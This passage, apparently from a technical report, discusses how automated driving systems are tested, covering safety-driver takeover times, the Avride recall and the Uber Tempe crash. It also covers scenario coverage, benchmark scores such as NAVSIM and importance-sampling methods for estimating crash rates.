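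Replaying the other driver's recorded movements does not solve this, because that driver was responding to a car that had steered back into its lane. Engineers need a model of how people react, and one that makes other drivers too alert will make the controller look safer than it is. In the example of the 300 interventions, lowering the average probability from 4% to 1% would reduce the estimate from 14 dangerous errors to 5. A controller that drives from camera images is harder to simulate, because the simulator must also produce images from positions the real car never reached.

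Engineers can check the models against real events, including crashes and near misses in which the safety driver did not intervene. Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development* describes a 2020 panel at which Chris Gerdes of Stanford University made a similar point about simulators in general. He argued that without testing on public roads, his team would not know how wrong its models were.

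### The Avride crashes

In 2026, the robotaxi developer Avride had to recall its software after a series of crashes that happened with a human supervisor in the driver's seat. Avride had offered public rides in Dallas since December 2025. On 6 May, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the investigation, the automated driving system was driving under an operator's supervision in every case. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

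NHTSA's investigators watched videos of all the crashes. In some, the cars changed lanes and hit vehicles beside them or cut directly in front of them. In others, the cars failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead, or for vehicles entering their lane. Some hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency wrote that this behavior might show both "inappropriate assertiveness" and a lack of competence.

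Avride filed a recall covering 223 vehicles on 19 August. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company acknowledged that its cars could swerve, merge or change lanes without leaving enough room for a vehicle alongside, and that this could happen with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. Avride put the number of incidents behind the investigation at 21, not 16, and attributed the fault to the software making inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". An alert triggered by low confidence would not warn the operator of such a manoeuvre.

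Neither document gives the distance driven or the number of errors that operators caught, so nobody can calculate the controller's own error rate from them. Sixteen crashes would imply about 160 dangerous errors if the operators caught 90% of them, and about 1,600 if they caught 99%. Avride is better placed to estimate the rate, since its review of the incidents used disengagement data and records of near misses.

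Operators' lack of time to react explains the crashes involving sudden lane changes better than the others. An object partly blocking the lane is often visible for several seconds, and we might expect a trained operator to brake for it. The operators may have been inattentive, or they may have trusted the car to brake until it was too late. The recall addresses only the sideways manoeuvres and does not show why the operators failed to brake in time in the other crashes.

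Avride changed both the controller and the supervision. Three software updates released between January and March restricted lane changes and blocked them when the system detected a possible conflict. The last of these reached all the affected cars by 27 April, before NHTSA opened its investigation. Another update, which Avride was still installing in August, warns the operator of a possible collision during a sideways manoeuvre. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), gives 31 August as the date for completing the updates.

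In the formula, the restrictions on lane changes should lower r and the warning should raise c. If Avride's crash rate falls after the warning arrives, the company should not count the drop as evidence that its cars are closer to driving without an operator.

### Whether the road test itself is safe

Supporters of testing on public roads despite these risks argue that other methods cannot supply the same information. At the 2020 panel, Chris Urmson, head of the self-driving lorry developer Aurora, described a cycle in which engineers record real traffic from cars with human drivers, rerun and vary the difficult situations in simulation, and then return to the road to check the software. He considered this much more efficient than using only simulators and closed courses.

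Developers can get some of that information at less risk by running the software in shadow mode, where it proposes actions while a human does all the driving. Engineers can see what it would have done in real traffic, and its mistakes cannot hurt anyone. But shadow mode is an open-loop test, so other people react to the human's driving and the software never has to recover from its own errors. To learn how a controller and real traffic affect each other, a developer eventually has to let the controller drive.

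Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, goes further and opposes detailed federal rules as a precondition for road tests. It argues that regulators normally adopt technical standards from private bodies, and that developers need road tests to work out what those standards should be. This is a reasonable argument against fixing the design of automated vehicles too early. It is a much weaker argument against regulating the tests, because a company can show that it has trained its drivers and checked its brakes before anyone knows the best way to build a robotaxi.

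Other road users have not agreed to take part in a supervised road test, so a company should be able to argue in advance that the driver and the vehicle together are acceptably safe. That argument depends on how often the controller makes dangerous errors and what share of them the driver catches, and having a safety driver on board does not establish either figure. To match the US human rate of about one reported crash every 850,000 km, a company whose drivers catch 99% of dangerous errors needs a controller that makes no more than one every 8,500 km. If they catch only 90%, the controller has to be ten times better.

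The safety argument also has to cover the equipment that lets the driver take over from the software, because a driver who reacts in time still cannot prevent a crash if the software keeps control of the steering. Koopman accepts that a prototype will not meet every production standard, but he argues that its emergency stop and takeover functions should meet ISO 26262, the international standard for failures in vehicle electronics. In J3018, SAE International (2020) assumes that developers have already identified hazards in the vehicle and tested their safeguards against them. It also advises against adjusting the driving software during a road test unless a qualified person has first judged the risk acceptable.

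California DMV rules now require a company to test in controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain (ODD) as closely as practicable, and to describe its safety case, before it tests with a safety driver. A closed course is useful here because the company can test the takeover controls and find out which staged errors its drivers miss.

These results will not give precise values for r or c, so the first road tests should not depend on having them. A company can start with two people in the car on quiet roads at low speeds, where they have more time to respond to an error and a crash is likely to do less harm. It can then compare the errors and catches on the road with what it predicted, and move to harder conditions only if the predictions hold.

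## Whether a person can take over in time

Safety drivers catch many errors on the road, as they did in the Ohio project, and people often argue that a human will catch the faults a closed-course test misses. But taking over takes time, and the time available depends on the car's speed, the kind of error and what the person was doing when the error began.

### The steps of a takeover

To take over, a person has to:

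1. notice that something is wrong
2. look at the part of the scene that matters
3. understand what is happening and what the car is about to do
4. decide whether to brake, steer or do both
5. act, which may mean first moving their hands and feet to the controls
6. stabilise the car at a safe speed and position

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*. They point out that a warning can get a driver's attention and still leave too little time to understand the situation. Holding a foot over the brake shortens only the fifth step.

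A Level 3 system requests a takeover when it detects that it has reached its limits, usually with a sound and a message, so the driver can easily tell that they need to act. A safety driver, or someone driving a car with a Level 2 feature, usually has to notice the problem without an alert, because the software has not detected its own mistake.

To take over unprompted, a driver must also judge whether the system will cope, which is difficult. Suppose a car normally starts braking 80 m before a stationary queue. Before that point, the driver cannot tell whether it will brake, so they can see a failure only after losing some of the usual stopping distance. Drivers could avoid this by always taking over earlier, but then the company would never find out how its car handles queues.

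### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from a request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies' 520 group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

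The range is wide partly because people take longer when they have longer. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of what causes the differences:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
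| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| A request, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each.

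Zhang and colleagues caution against using their results to decide how much warning is safe. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the rest used simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. The averages left out participants who never responded. Most of the studies tested people repeatedly, which makes their responses faster. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request to take over, so the data provide the least evidence about the safety driver's usual task, which is to take over without one.

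Crashes also depend more on the slowest responses than on the average. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, about one takeover in twelve would take more than 7 seconds. The situation was not urgent, so some of those drivers could probably have responded faster.

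Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds' warning to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that this may be too little for most drivers in real conditions. The studies it compares recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, drivers in those studies needed 2.65 seconds to make their first deliberate input, and the recommended warning left them another 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre.

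The same review found a much shorter average, 1.14 seconds, across 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers. One possible reason is that test drivers are employed to watch the road, whereas many simulator participants were reading or using a phone. The figure is encouraging about attentive drivers, but it does not cover hazards that nobody noticed.

### What happens after the first input

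A driver who wrenches the wheel after one second has a short takeover time but may still crash. Researchers therefore measure takeover quality separately, using the remaining distance to other vehicles, how hard the driver brakes and steers, and the driver's own assessment.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) found that takeover time and quality depend on somewhat different things. The study analysed 466 takeovers by 57 people in a simulator, each with 7 seconds' warning of a crash ahead on a 100 km/h motorway. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster. Quality depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what drivers felt able to do and what the situation demanded.

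The type of hazard also affects how drivers take over. In *When Context Dominates*, another simulator experiment, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found that drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres around a moving pedestrian than around a stationary crash. Having a conversation or doing a memory task had less effect on how they controlled the car. This fits the meta-analysis, in which tasks that occupied the eyes or hands slowed people down but purely mental ones had no clear effect.

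*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. It analyses the 6,206 in which the car stayed in its lane or kept following another vehicle, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system had switched off.

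In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

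Time to collision can keep falling even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s. If the car ahead keeps its speed, braking at just over 2.5 m/s² is enough to avoid hitting it, but the time to collision falls at first unless the driver brakes at more than 5 m/s². Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds. Their results do show that the danger often grows after the person takes control, so a supervisor who waits until the last moment acts too late. Because the dataset consists of takeovers, it cannot show how often drivers missed a hazard altogether.

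### The same reaction at two speeds

In DrivingBench, the human supervisor kept a foot over the brake of a car that could travel at up to 3.5 m/s. A car on a motorway travels at about 30 m/s (108 km/h). If braking begins after t seconds, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed and a is the braking rate, which the table takes as 7 m/s², hard braking on a dry road.

| Time before braking | Distance covered first, at 3.5 m/s | Total to stop | Distance covered first, at 30 m/s | Total to stop |
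|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.5 m | 4.4 m | 30 m | 94 m |
| 3 s | 10.5 m | 11.4 m | 90 m | 154 m |
| 7 s | 24.5 m | 25.4 m | 210 m | 274 m |

In the car park, a supervisor who reacts within a second can stop the car in about its own length. The supervisor can therefore wait to see whether the model turns as it approaches a kerb and still prevent a collision. On a motorway, with the same reaction time, the car takes nearly 100 m to stop.

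Sideways errors leave even less time. A car pointing 3° away from its lane's direction takes more than five seconds to cross a 1 m gap to the vehicle beside it at 3.5 m/s, but only about 0.6 seconds at 30 m/s. Braking would not prevent the collision at 30 m/s, so the driver would have to steer, and steering too sharply at that speed can cause a different crash. A supervisor's perfect record in a car park is therefore little reason to expect the same person to keep a motorway test safe.

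### Why attention declines

Watching a machine that rarely needs help is tiring. Liang, Calvert and van Lint distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can also come from long, monotonous monitoring. A well-rested driver can therefore become fatigued without feeling sleepy. Both conditions leave the driver with less mental capacity to work out what is happening when something goes wrong.

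Drivers also learn from experience how much attention a system seems to need, so a more reliable system can leave them less ready to take over. A driver who keeps glancing at a phone will soon get a fright if the car makes a dangerous error every hour. If the car makes one every thousand hours, the same driver can look away every day for months without consequences, and each uneventful glance makes the next seem safer. This reliance on a system that has worked so far is called automation complacency.

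Short experiments are poorly suited to measuring whether a safety driver can take over in time. In the study by Liang, Kästle and colleagues, the request came 30 to 60 seconds into each drive, and participants knew that one was coming. Wang, Luo and colleagues used 20 minutes of monotonous simulated driving, but technical problems left them with only 33 of 54 planned trials, too few for firm conclusions. Neither study resembles the work of a safety driver who has already had many uneventful shifts. In the meta-analysis, people responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request, which suggests that this difference matters.

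### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's prototype automated driving system, with one operator in the driver's seat. The investigation report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and cameras:

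| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path is stationary or along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classification changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
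| 1.5 s | Classification changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Classification changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Suppression continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Operator's steering switches the system off | Steers left |

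The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never recognized that she was walking across the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

Uber had added the one-second suppression to stop false alarms from causing violent braking. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took control, but it did not alert the operator. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors,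 the disabled system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

These choices left the operator as the main protection against a collision. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

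The distances support that conclusion. When radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 107 m away, with nothing blocking the operator's view. A driver who took the meta-analysis average of 2.72 seconds to respond would have covered 54 m before braking and could have stopped in another 29 m. When the operator looked up, the car was about 18 m from the point of impact. Even with the hardest braking police thought possible on that road, it would have needed about 20 m to stop.

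Nineteen minutes earlier, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She could respond to a request, but avoiding the crash required her to take over unprompted. By the time the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 m away.

She had also completed a three-week training programme that included closed-course exercises with motorised pedestrian dummies, some of which crossed the road where there was no crossing. Such training can teach people to recognise a hazard, but it cannot keep them watching the road on the seventy-fourth lap of a familiar route.

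Uber's supervision made the problem worse. In autumn 2017, the company went from two operators per car to one, relying on a simpler tablet for recording events. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber had a camera facing the operator, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem. In less than a year, these checks identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

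There was little warning in Uber's earlier driving record. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and the test car was the striking vehicle in only two. The operators' interventions helped produce those figures, as they do in any record of supervised driving.

### Which remedies help

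A camera that monitors the driver addresses the most obvious failure in Tempe. After the crash, Uber installed one that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. With a three-second threshold, the chime would have sounded about three seconds before the impact. To stop in time, the operator would have had to look up, understand the situation and brake within about a second and a half. The reports would probably have helped more, because she looked away for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes, and a supervisor could have intervened.

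Cameras can show where drivers are looking but not whether they have understood what they see. Azimi and colleagues discuss heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity as additional signs of readiness. Liang, Calvert and van Lint consider sensors for a driver's mental state less established and prone to interference from movement and other noise.

Uber also cut the maximum shift in the driver's seat from 10 hours to 4, with a required break after 2. This should reduce fatigue, but it would not have prevented the Tempe crash. The operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was fatigued.

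The NTSB criticised Uber for removing the second operator, and Uber brought the role back. Two operators watch the same road from nearly the same place, and both may have learned to trust the car, so they probably miss many of the same hazards. If each missed 10% of hazards, both would therefore probably miss more than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The second operator also has to warn the driver, and a sudden swerve doesn't leave time for that. A second operator may help most by discouraging the driver from distractions such as watching television.

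Asking the driver to take over earlier helps when the system can predict its limits, for example at the end of a mapped area. Early warning is harder to give for an unexpected obstacle. At 30 m/s, a seven-second warning requires detecting the obstacle 210 m away, which is beyond the 180 m range of the radar on Uber's test car. Drivers may also dismiss very early requests as false alarms. If the software misjudges a situation without detecting its error, it will not request help at all.

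Reducing speed helps even if the operator's attention does not improve. When Uber resumed testing, it cut its maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph, which reduces the braking distance by more than two-thirds. It also stopped suppressing braking in emergencies and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, so the car no longer relied only on an operator who might be distracted. But a test at 25 mph provides little evidence about driving at 45 mph.

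### When nobody is ready

A driverless taxi has no one to take over, and a Level 3 driver may be asleep or unconscious when the request comes. If nobody responds, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Uber's prototype could do part of this near the edge of its mapped area, where it warned the operator and began to slow down if nobody took control. After a sudden fault, it just sounded an alert, which is acceptable only if someone is ready to drive.

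The safest place to stop depends on the road. In an empty car park, a car can usually stop where it is. On a motorway, a following driver travelling at 30 m/s who takes two seconds to react needs about 124 m to stop. If the car has stopped in its lane just beyond a bend, the driver may not see it soon enough. Stopping in place can also block an ambulance or leave the car on a railway crossing.

The hard shoulder or the next exit is often safer, but to reach it the car must keep steering, detect other traffic and perhaps change lanes, possibly after losing a sensor or its main power supply. A driverless car therefore needs enough backup equipment to get there. Where it should stop also depends on what has failed. A car that has lost all its forward sensors should stop within the stretch of road it last detected as clear, while one that has lost a single camera may do better to continue slowly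 to a lay-by.

Testers can check these responses on a closed course by injecting faults. It is much harder to test whether a learned controller will detect that it has misread a scene. If it is confident in its mistake, as Avride's software was before some of its lane changes, it will keep driving instead of finding a place to stop.

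## Scenario tests and simulation

Developers add to the evidence from closed-course tests mainly through simulation. How much simulation adds depends on which situations they simulate and whether the results carry over to real driving.

### From a description to a test

A scenario starts as a description, such as "another vehicle cuts in ahead of the test car". To run it, engineers choose parameters, give each one a range, and pick a single value from each range. They often call the description a functional scenario, the parameter ranges a logical scenario, and the chosen values a concrete scenario.

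In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a cut-in at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, using two parameters, the initial gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds. The vehicle cutting in follows a fixed curve at constant speed. A real driver might brake or hesitate halfway, so the test leaves out some situations that the term "cut-in" covers.

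To find realistic ranges, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded traffic. They then calculated how hard the test car would have to brake to avoid a collision. If it starts braking immediately, the answer is

a = (Δv)² / (2d)

Here Δv is the closing speed and d is the gap. If a vehicle cuts in 10 m ahead while travelling 5 m/s slower, the test car has to brake at 1.25 m/s², which is gentle. If the vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the test car has to brake at 5 m/s². Waiting half a second before braking would then use up half the gap and double the required braking to 10 m/s², about the most a car can achieve on dry asphalt.

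Liu and colleagues compared these figures with how hard people brake in real cut-ins and sorted the parameter combinations into five risk levels. Trivial cases need almost no response. High-risk cases need harder braking than about 99% of the recorded human responses, and infeasible cases need harder braking than any of those responses. The researchers dropped the trivial and infeasible cases and divided the rest of the parameter space into cells, with more cells where the risk was high. The centre of each cell became a concrete test, giving 46 in total.

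They ran each test three times and counted any collision as a failure. Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, failed 14 of the 46.

### Why a large scenario library can miss a failure

Coverage measures how much of the range of possible situations a set of tests explores. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a number from 0 to 1, relative to the property that the tests are meant to check. For ordinary software, coverage might be the share of lines of code that the tests run. A neural network runs much the same code for every image, so that measure is of little use and testers have to measure coverage over situations instead.

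The number of situations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Testing ten values for each of two parameters takes 100 tests, but a cut-in can also vary in road grip, light, the size of the other vehicle and how abruptly it moves over. With ten parameters, the same grid would need 10 billion tests. A library of 40,000 scenarios, the size Waymo reported in 2020, could fill the grid for four parameters but not for five.

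Failures can also lie between the points of a grid. Suppose a controller fails only when the gap is within a particular half-metre of a 50 m range and the speed difference is within a particular 0.2 m/s of a 10 m/s range. A random test has a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting both, and a set of 1,000 random tests would miss the failure 82% of the time.

Li and colleagues found failures of this kind in four open-source driving systems: Apollo, Autoware and the ones associated with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The failures included accidents and traffic violations that depended on precise positions and speeds. The researchers calculated which situations to test, focusing on the moment when a car stops driving cautiously and commits to a manoeuvre, such as pulling out into a junction. They positioned the other vehicles so that a safe action was only just possible.

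The researchers argue that a system that passes these critical tests will also pass easier ones, which would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. This assumes the system behaves rationally, and a learned controller may not. In tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, one model drove around a work zone perfectly until they removed the traffic cones.

Coverage can also be described by type of crash. Mcity's 14 scenarios, which include the cut-in, represent 71.5% of the crashes in the area it modelled. But that percentage comes from ordinary traffic, and a learned controller may crash in ways that people rarely do. The percentage also does not measure how thoroughly the tests explore each scenario. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) adds that most scenario methods can handle only short stretches of driving with few other road users, so they may miss a crash that develops over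 a minute in heavy traffic.

### Recorded traffic and reacting traffic

Developers can also take traffic from recordings, which contain combinations of events that nobody would think to script. They then have to decide what the recorded road users should do when the test car departs from the original drive.

| Method | Test car | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop scoring | Proposes a path but does not follow it | Repeat the recording |
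| Closed-loop replay | Follows its own path | Repeat the recording |
| Reactive simulation | Follows its own path | Respond according to a model of behaviour |

Open-loop scoring takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, but Guan and colleagues point out that it often penalises a good plan merely for differing from the human driver's. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores only as supporting evidence.

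In closed-loop replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. If the test car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may drive into it. A similar problem arises when a vehicle enters partway through a recording, because it can appear in the space that the test car now occupies. *DriveZero* (2026), a driving system from the carmaker Xiaomi, therefore adds such vehicles during training only if the test car is within 5 m of its own recorded position and there would be no collision.

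Reactive simulation avoids these problems by letting software drive the other cars. The software often uses the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds. Scores then depend on how well the formula represents real drivers.

The nuPlan benchmark, which is built from real drives, can use either replayed or reacting vehicles. *DriveZero* reports the scores for a test car that simply repeats the human's recorded driving:

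| nuPlan test set | Other vehicles replayed | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| Test14-random | 94.0 | 75.9 |
| Test14-hard | 86.0 | 68.8 |

The recorded driving is the same in both columns, but its scores fall because the simulated drivers behave differently from the real ones, and a recording cannot adapt to them as a person would. In simulated traffic that reacts to the car on Test14-random, Xiaomi's controller DriveRL scored 95.0 and the recording scored 75.9. This shows that DriveRL adapts better than a recording, but it does not show that DriveRL drives better than a person.

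### How far offline scores predict driving

Researchers can check open-loop scores by comparing them with the same models' closed-loop results. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) did this in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* for 82 versions of one driving model on 36 routes in CARLA. They measured how well the versions' errors on recorded driving correlated with their closed-loop driving scores, where a correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction. Two error measures that had worked well in an earlier, simpler study reached only 0.22 and 0.56.

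Average errors predict driving scores poorly, partly because most recorded driving is uneventful. Aich and colleagues therefore gave more weight to moments when the model was uncertain. They ran it several times on the same input while randomly switching off parts of the network, and treated disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. This weighting raised the correlation between errors and driving scores to 0.69, which still leaves about half of the variation in scores unexplained. When the researchers drove a radio-controlled car along a pedestrian walkway, a simpler unweighted error predicted the driving score better.

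NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, combines features of open-loop and closed-loop tests. The driving system plans once from recorded sensor data, and a simulated car follows the plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the published NAVSIM scores of eight methods with their closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive. The rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though some methods were in a different order.

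NAVSIM's progress score had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop results, but its collision score had a correlation of only 0.45, which could easily be due to chance with only eight methods. Most leading systems score 98 or 99 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, so the score barely distinguishes them. A good NAVSIM score is therefore some evidence that a system will do well on Bench2Drive, but weaker evidence that it will avoid collisions.

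### DriveZero and the human reference

In September 2026, DriveZero became the first end-to-end system to outscore the human driver on NAVSIM's original test. Its developers first trained DriveRL by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, giving it the exact positions of surrounding objects. They then trained DriveZero, which relies on cameras, to reproduce DriveRL's paths. Neither system learned by copying human trajectories.

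For each scene, NAVSIM calculates

score = collisions × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Averaged over all scenes and expressed as percentages, the results were:

| Component | Human driver | DriveZero |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
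| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.3 |

DriveZero did worse than the human on all three safety components but scored higher overall because it made more progress. Its five extra points for progress raised the weighted average by about 2.1 points, while the 2.7 points it lost on time to collision lowered it by about 1.1. The human had no collisions. If every collision scored zero, DriveZero's collision score of 99.2 would mean that it was at fault for a collision in one scene in 125.

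Some of the extra progress is probably a real improvement, because Xiaomi shows scenes where the human hesitated although the road ahead was clear. But the benchmark's designers chose how to weight progress against safety, and the human would have had the higher score if the penalty for collisions had been heavier.

DriveZero scored much lower in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs scenes from real recordings. Without further training, it completed 54.5% of the route on average and scored 46.6 out of 100, with 81.9 on easy scenarios but only 24.7 on hard ones. Its average score was still 8.1 points above the best earlier result. The benchmarks use different scales, so the drop from 95.3 on NAVSIM to 46.6 does not measure how much worse the system drives, but the NAVSIM score clearly does not mean that it has mastered driving.

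These scores are also not crash rates. The largest of the three nuPlan test sets, for example, contains 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each, which is less than five hours of driving. Reported crashes are so rare in human driving that a test this short cannot show whether a system has fewer.

### Testing rare events more often

A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic also reproduces its long uneventful periods. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the test and then corrects the result for their true frequency. If a situation x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, each result counts with the weight

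w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is very tight, and a controller crashes in 10% of tight cut-ins but never in others. Its true crash rate is then one per 100,000 cut-ins. Testers who don't know this rate run 1,000 simulated cut-ins and make half of them tight:

| | Tight cut-ins | Other cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real cut-ins, p | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share of tests, q | 50% | 50% |
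| Weight, p/q | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
| Tests | 500 | 500 |
| Crashes | 50 | 0 |

estimated crash rate = (50 × 0.0002 + 0 × 1.9998) / 1,000 = 0.00001

This is the correct rate. To estimate it as precisely without importance sampling, the testers would need about 5 million simulated cut-ins.

The method depends on testers correctly guessing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the controller also crashes in one of every 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, which doubles its true crash rate. The 500 ordinary tests would almost certainly miss this, and the estimate would be half the true rate. If one such crash did occur, its weight of nearly 2 would make the estimate about 100 times too high. The method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. This matters for learned controllers because they can fail in situations that look easy. As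 a precaution, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes building q from several distributions that together cover the most likely dangerous situations, but testers must still know which situations those are.

An error in p is worse because running more tests doesn't correct it and only makes the testers more confident in the wrong crash rate. If one in 2,000 cut-ins is actually tight, the controller crashes once per 20,000 cut-ins, five times as often as the testers calculated. If the traffic model leaves out an event altogether, such as a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard, the estimate omits any crashes that event causes.

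### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling is harder for a whole drive than for a single cut-in. Dozens of vehicles may each choose an action ten times a second, and the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of all those choices. If testers made every driver more aggressive, the weights would vary so much that the estimate would be useless.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, solved this by leaving most traffic unchanged. At critical moments, their software makes the vehicle that poses the greatest danger to the test car more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the size of that increase. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for making the estimated crash rate more precise, not for causing as many crashes as possible.

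Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because almost all of the training data is irrelevant to crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when the other vehicles' actions could not significantly affect the risk, and joined the remaining moments together. The method is named for the denser information this produces. In a simpler experiment, where they trained traffic to make a test car crash, they removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned the task, while one trained on all the data did not.

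Feng and colleagues then measured the crash rate of a simulated car over 400 m drives on a two-lane motorway. In ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed about once every 6.3 million drives. They wanted an estimate accurate to within 30% at 90% confidence, which requires (1.645 / 0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes, or about 190 million drives in ordinary traffic. With the trained traffic, 91,000 drives were enough on average, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25 km drives, the method reduced the number of drives needed by a factor of about 940.

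They also tested a real car running Autoware on two tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles. The tests needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each in ordinary simulated traffic. They used a simplified traffic model to keep the experiment manageable. The university's announcement, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (Mcity, 2023), says the method can reduce test miles by 99.99%.

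Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the trained traffic gives the same crash rate on average as the ordinary simulated traffic. The method saves time but does not make the traffic model more accurate. Their experiments varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, so the results do not cover rain or pedestrians. The method speeds up the search only for crashes that its measure of danger predicts. If a learned controller swerves off an empty road, for example, making other drivers more aggressive will not reveal this fault any sooner.

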